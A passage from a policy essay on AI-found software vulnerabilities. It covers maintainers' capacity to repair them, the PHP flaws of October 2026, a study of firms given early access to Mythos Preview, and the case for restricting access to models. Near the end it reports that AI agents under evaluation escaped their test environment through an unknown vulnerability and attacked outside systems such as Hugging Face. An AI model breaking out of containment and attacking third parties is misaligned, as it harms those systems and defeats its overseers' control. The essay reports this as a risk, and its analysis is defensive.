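cost per accepted fix = (generating candidates + validating them + preparing a remedy + maintainers' triage and review) ÷ number of genuine vulnerabilities

Language models have made the first step easy. If a finder stops there and emails the results, the maintainer has to do the other three. To raise capacity, someone has to make those steps easier or give them to people paid to do them.

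The clearest successes come from organisations that scan their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model. It rated 180 of the 271 as high severity. In April 2026 it fixed 423 security bugs from all sources. Mozilla had connected the model to its fuzzing system, which already removed duplicates, filed bugs, tested patches and fed them into releases. It also employs people who know the code and can ship fixes without anyone else's permission.

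Other owners have sped up too. Anthropic's customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with its Claude Security tool, and the company attributes the speed largely to customers fixing their own code. Microsoft's June 2026 updates fixed 360 browser flaws, about ten times the usual monthly number, according to Rapid7's *Patch Tuesday June 2026* (2026). These figures cover only shipped fixes, and none of these companies has said how many findings it has yet to fix. Access to a model doesn't help an owner who lacks the staff to act on its findings. Quincy Castro, security chief at the software company Chainguard, told Poireault that banks had used frontier models to find vulnerabilities that they were not equipped to fix.

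Volunteer projects need somebody else to confirm the flaws AI finds and propose fixes. GitHub and Microsoft tried this in a pilot named after MDASH, the AI security system described in Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026). Wolf and Cochran report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026) that the pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects. According to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven researchers confirmed each remaining flaw by hand and proposed a specific fix. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99.

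That 56% is more than double the rate for Anthropic's reviewed reports, and the checking took little work. The researchers spent about two days on each project. Even if all seven worked full-time, the total was 84 person-days, or less than one per report. But the six projects, which include ImageMagick and Netty, all came from a GitHub funding programme for open-source security, so they may have been readier to respond than most. Only 14 of the fixes had reached an official release, so the other 41 were not yet protecting ordinary users.

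Usable patches can help maintainers fix flaws, but Patch the Planet's figures show the limits of that help. Maintainers merged 69% of the patches it submitted, yet only 24% of the flaws it reported had been fixed. The most likely explanation is that it submitted no patches for most of those flaws.

Finders can also send reports more slowly. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down so that they could design patches. In Faghani's terms, pacing keeps the load low enough for triage to work, but it does not increase r. The finder holds the backlog instead of the maintainer, and the unreported flaws remain in the software, where somebody else could discover them.

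Money could increase r if it paid for reviewers' time. Lbath and colleagues advise funders to spend more on review, patches and backports (fixes adapted to older versions) than on further findings. Much of the help is less direct. GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* announces $5.5 million in cloud credits and funding for training and expertise, which may make maintainers better at security work without giving them more time for it. In July, the US government launched Gold Eagle, a planned clearinghouse for receiving and patching vulnerabilities, and industry groups announced at least five repair initiatives within about two months. Their effect will depend on how many engineers they assign to other people's code.

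### Can AI write the patches?

Repair might keep pace with discovery if models could also write reliable patches. But in the title of a report that Lbath and colleagues cite, the password-manager company 1Password describes AI-written patches for complex, novel vulnerabilities as often being "fix-like artifacts with embedded defects". 1Password made this claim about frontier models' vulnerability patches in general in the original August 2026 version, then narrowed it to patches for complex, novel vulnerabilities in the November revision.

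Such patches are hard to catch because the obvious test, rerunning the proof of concept, shows only that the program no longer crashes on that input. The underlying mistake may still be reachable by another route, or the patch may break a feature that the test suite doesn't cover. Automated checking only partly solves this problem. On one benchmark, a language model that judged fixes for known vulnerabilities agreed with a careful human reading in 85% of cases.

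Results from real projects are better. OpenAI's Defense Factory, which finds and fixes flaws for partner organisations, reported that 0.53% of its fixes had to be rolled back. Linux maintainers accepted every patch submitted by an agent called PortGPT, although it had the easier task of adapting existing fixes to older versions of the kernel. Neither figure is conclusive, because people roll back a patch when they notice that it has broken something, and an incomplete security fix can go unnoticed for years. Human patches fail too, at a rate of 7% in the older study of security fixes. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to examine human and AI patches for the same flaws equally closely.

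Developers are already using AI coding agents to fix vulnerabilities. Segal and colleagues identified 469 GitHub advisories linked to signs of these agents, 448 of them with an explicit credit in the fix. Of the 469, 249 concerned high-severity or critical flaws. GitHub took about as long to review these advisories as others from the same months, but review time measures GitHub's own processing, not whether the patches were sound.

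For now, somebody who understands the code has to read the patch. Mozilla employs such people and has a large test suite, so a mostly correct draft can save it time. A volunteer who receives the same draft from a stranger has to work out what the flaw is, whether the patch removes it and what else the change affects. The volunteer may still have to write the fix, as curl's maintainers often did after receiving OSS Scanner's suggestions.

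## Does the backlog help attackers more than defenders?

Until a maintainer patches a flaw, attackers have to find it independently, and a growing backlog gives them more time to find and exploit it. Clearing the backlog removes that extra time, but attackers can then study each patch to find the flaw it fixes and exploit it against users who haven't updated.

### Before the patch: rediscovery

The 2017 estimate that other people rediscover 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year comes from RAND, an American research institute. At that rate, 94.3% of flaws are still undiscovered by anyone else after a year. If the risk is constant over time, and m is the rediscovery rate as a multiple of RAND's, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within t days is:

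1 − 0.943^(m × t ÷ 365)

| Days the flaw stays secret | Chance of rediscovery at RAND's rate | At ten times that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.5% | 4.7% |
| 60 | 1.0% | 9.2% |
| 90 | 1.4% | 13.5% |
| 365 | 5.7% | 44% |

A backlog matters much more if AI has made rediscovery common. Of the 4,458 reported but unpatched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard in November, other people would find about 64 within 90 days at RAND's rate. At ten times that rate, which is only illustrative, they would find about 600. Many of the unpatched flaws are minor, and the second finder may well be another defender.

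The table also shows why deadlines are moving to 30 days. At the higher rate, cutting the secret period from 90 days to 30 reduces the risk by almost two thirds, provided the maintainer can produce a fix in 30 days. If not, the finder publishes the details before users have a patch.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Roughly 70% of websites run on PHP. On 21 October 2026, its developers fixed two critical flaws that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that, in one of them, a request could hit PHP's memory limit while PHP was initialising data. PHP then left the partly initialised data behind and later treated it as valid.

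One of the two PHP flaws that the security firm Calif reported on 11 August 2026 had already been in the backlog for about two years. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that a security audit found it in 2024, but every possible fix risked breaking other software or creating new problems. Work on a fix repeatedly stalled because nobody knew how to use the flaw to run code, and the few developers who understood that part of PHP were busy. After Calif's report, both flaws became the team's top priority. A flaw can therefore remain a low priority in a backlog until someone uses AI to work out how to exploit it.

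OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Trail of Bits also found the flaws. The finders were not working independently, which weakens Lbath and colleagues' count of three reports within six weeks as evidence of rediscovery. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, says that Calif was auditing PHP as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme in which Trail of Bits also takes part. The case shows that people who point similar models at the same code can find the same flaw, but it is weaker evidence of how often an unconnected attacker would.

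An attacker may have done so here. Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. According to Greig, rumours reached social media only around 19 October, so they can't explain the earliest attempts. The attackers could have found the flaws themselves, or they could have learned of them privately, since the PHP team had given software distributors the patch in advance.

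Secrecy then broke down when Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit and the software company Chainguard released the fix early. The early release let attackers study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Even so, Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks.

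### After the patch: a race to install it

Attackers have always been able to compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, but it took skill and time. The Decoder reported that AI turned patches into working exploits in 30 minutes, and Lbath and colleagues cite warnings from AI companies that exploits could follow fixes within hours.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites an academic benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of them (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120 (13%). But an attacker with many patches to choose from doesn't need a high success rate.

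Users are much slower to install patches, and firms can take months to update their own machines. When PHP released its emergency patches, an analysis cited by Greig counted 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them reported versions so old that the project no longer fixes them, and only 85,000 were running the latest releases available before the patches. Not all of these addresses were vulnerable, but the security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch. Mass exploitation attempts began shortly after the release.

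Clearing a backlog protects people who update automatically much more than people who don't. Releasing fixes in batches helps because one Firefox update delivers hundreds of them at once, but it also gives attackers hundreds of changes to examine.

A patch can also draw attention to a flaw without removing it. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws in November, including one left by an incomplete October fix.

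### Does finding flaws make software safer?

Eric Rescorla questioned whether looking for flaws is worthwhile in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). Publishing a fix reveals the flaw to attackers, who might never have found it. The search is worthwhile only if attackers would soon have found the same flaws, or if fixing them noticeably reduces the number left to find.

AI affects both of Rescorla's conditions. When finding flaws took rare skill, a flaw could stay hidden for decades, and leaving it alone was defensible. That choice is much riskier if an attacker can run a similar model over the same code for a few thousand dollars. This makes the first condition easier to meet, at least for flaws that widely available models can find.

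The effect on the pool of vulnerabilities is harder to judge. Bruce Schneier has framed the question as whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. Fixing 90 flaws removes 90% of them from a program that has 100, but only 0.9% from a program that has 10,000, which leaves attackers almost as many to exploit as before.

Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, is among those who expect the surge of discoveries to end once AI has swept old code, and Jonathan Corbet, editor of the Linux news site LWN, has reported similar views. The security engineer Alex Gaynor argues that fixing flaws one by one will not be enough. Research from before the surge does not clearly support either side. Lbath and colleagues cite one study that found no clear sign of flaws running out in mature software and another that found a decline in flaws in OpenBSD after years of audits. Even after those audits,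 Mythos Preview found its 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

Recent experience suggests that a single sweep doesn't find every vulnerability. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, and a few months later Mythos Preview found 271. curl looked nearly clean when Mythos Preview first scanned it, but the project fixed 24 vulnerabilities in its October release. More flaws become findable each time models improve, so a project may have to sweep the same code again with every new generation. Programmers also keep adding new code that needs checking.

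Schneier's percentages may nevertheless understate the value of fixing flaws, because they are based on every flaw being equally likely to be found. Attackers using similar models will probably find many of the same flaws as defenders. Suppose a program has 10,000 flaws but current models can find only 100 of them. Fixing 90 of those removes 0.9% of the total, but 90% of what an attacker with the same model could find. The benefit lasts until a better model comes out. Changes that prevent whole classes of flaw last longer. Lbath and colleagues found that established secure design practices have the best evidence among the 15 countermeasures they graded.

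### What happened when 13 firms got Mythos Preview

Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, used the launch of Project Glasswing to test whether early access to a strong model helps defenders. The study compares 13 firms that had access (the 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using any of its models. It covers October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch.

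Glasswing firms disclose far more flaws than most Chinese firms, so comparing totals would be misleading. Mosk instead compares how much each group changed, using this equation:

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

N is the number of vulnerabilities in a firm's products that became public in a month. The firm effect removes permanent differences between firms, and the month effect removes changes that affect all firms. β is the extra growth at firms with access. Mosk estimates it at 0.784, which corresponds to a rise of about 120%, or about 36 more disclosures per firm each month than the previous average of 29. Mosk's estimate shows no effect when the launch date is falsely set one year earlier.

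The extra flaws included serious ones, as disclosures of high-impact vulnerabilities rose about two and a half times. Flaws that firms credited to their own staff rose from about four per firm each month to 32, which suggests the firms were finding new flaws and not just publishing old reports.

Fixes did not slow down. For flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But this measure covers only flaws that vendors fixed and disclosed, so a hidden backlog could still be growing. Anthropic says its partners found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 flaws would take almost two years, although Anthropic's figure covers more organisations than Mosk studied.

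Independent researchers, who had no access to the model, also changed whose code they reported flaws in. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other vendors' code. Firms without access may therefore have received some of the benefit. However, the fall in reports on Glasswing firms' code may partly continue an earlier decline.

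### Fewer attacks, or more disclosures?

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. That share then fell by about 0.9 percentage points, or roughly two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. Most of the fall came from zero-days, the vulnerabilities that attackers were already exploiting at publication.

Mosk found no change in the number of exploited vulnerabilities when comparing the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. When the firms disclosed about 380 flaws a month, that was 1.7% of the total. If they disclose 760 and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share halves even though no attacks have been prevented.

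The zero-day share would also fall almost automatically as code scanning added thousands of flaws to the total. Firms often learn of a zero-day by detecting an attack, whereas attackers usually aren't using the flaws that scanning finds.

Still, the result gives no sign that the extra disclosures gave attackers much new material, which was Rescorla's worry. The new flaws scored as high as earlier ones on a standard system for predicting exploitation, and public exploit code for them grew roughly in line with disclosures, relative to the large non-Chinese firms. Actual attacks did not grow with it. Mosk attributes this to attackers having limited capacity and picking the flaws with the best return. If so, the surge of disclosures could become more harmful once attackers use AI to automate the rest of an attack.

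The estimates of exploitation are imprecise. Attacks on the Glasswing firms did not double, but a smaller rise or fall could have gone undetected. In the main comparison period, attackers exploited only eight flaws in Chinese firms' products within three months of publication, against 59 for the Glasswing firms. The first evidence of an attack also appears later for Chinese products, at a median of 175 days after publication, compared with the day of publication for the Glasswing firms. Mosk calls the fall in the exploited share suggestive, not established.

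The estimated rise in disclosures also depends on the comparison group. It was about 40%, rather than 120%, when measured against the 26 large non-Chinese firms, though that comparison stops in May because some of those firms may have gained access in June. Chinese firms also lacked other leading American models, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month as the Glasswing launch, so Mosk's figure of 120% may include some of the effect of better American AI in general. The study doesn't measure whether users installed the fixes.

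### Are attacks coming sooner?

If AI were giving attackers a clear advantage, the time between disclosure and attack should be shrinking. Data from the security firm VulnCheck show a flat trend, and Lbath and colleagues saw no noticeable shift. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, reported that its average time to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023, but that fall came before AI systems began finding flaws in real software, so it must have other causes.

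These measures depend heavily on which attacks people notice. Among exploited flaws published before the Glasswing launch, Mosk found that the median time to the first evidence of exploitation was zero days for Glasswing firms, 6 for the 26 large non-Chinese firms and 17 for the remaining non-Chinese vendors. That last group ranges from Samsung and Dell to makers of website plugins. If investigators see more attacks on one kind of product, the average can change even when attackers work no faster. The dates also record when an attack became publicly known, which may be long after it began.

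Attackers also break in without exploiting vulnerabilities. In Verizon's 2025 figures, cited by Pesoli and colleagues, exploited vulnerabilities accounted for 20% of breaches, stolen or misused credentials for 22% and phishing for 16%. Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with tens of thousands of flaws disclosed that year. Pesoli and colleagues therefore argue that cheaper bug-finding doesn't directly lead to more attacks. Turning a crash into a reliable attack on a well-defended system is still a separate job, and in 2024 a broker was offering $5 million to $7 million for a working iPhone exploit.

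### Does restricting models buy useful time?

Anthropic and OpenAI limit access to their strongest security models so that defenders can use them first. The PHP case offers some support for this policy. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that Calif found the flaws through an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted models. OpenAI said that AI had found them before attackers did, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). Attempts to exploit the flaws began before the fix was released, but the developers had already been working on it for over two months. Without that work, attackers could have had much longer to exploit them.

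However, the head start is short. Z.ai's open-weight model nearly matched Mythos Preview on browser exploits within four months. That is long enough for a typical vendor to fix a flaw reported on the first day, since the median time to a fix for Zero Day Initiative reports is about 100 days, but it isn't long enough for the fix to reach most slow-moving organisations. Many flaws will also be found late in the period or wait in a queue. Firms such as Mozilla, which can repair their own code and send updates directly to users, gain the most. A volunteer project with no spare reviewers may learn about more flaws but gain little else.

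Restricting access to a model also excludes some defenders. Mosk notes that Chinese and Russian firms could not use Mythos Preview, although people in many countries use their products. Independent researchers had no access either. On one test of exploit-building, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, far above the 21.4 scored by GLM-5.2, the best-scoring Chinese model in the study. Excluding Chinese and Russian firms makes it harder for attackers in those countries to get the model through them, but it also leaves flaws in software that other people depend on.

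A model can still pose risks when it is kept private. In July 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape their test environment and attacked several systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reports of unfixed vulnerabilities are another risk, because anyone who stole them would have the model's findings without needing the model.

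A restriction of a few months is probably worthwhile for software whose owners can fix flaws and deliver updates in that time. For other software, its value depends on whether someone pays for reviewers and helps users install the fixes before comparable models become widely available.
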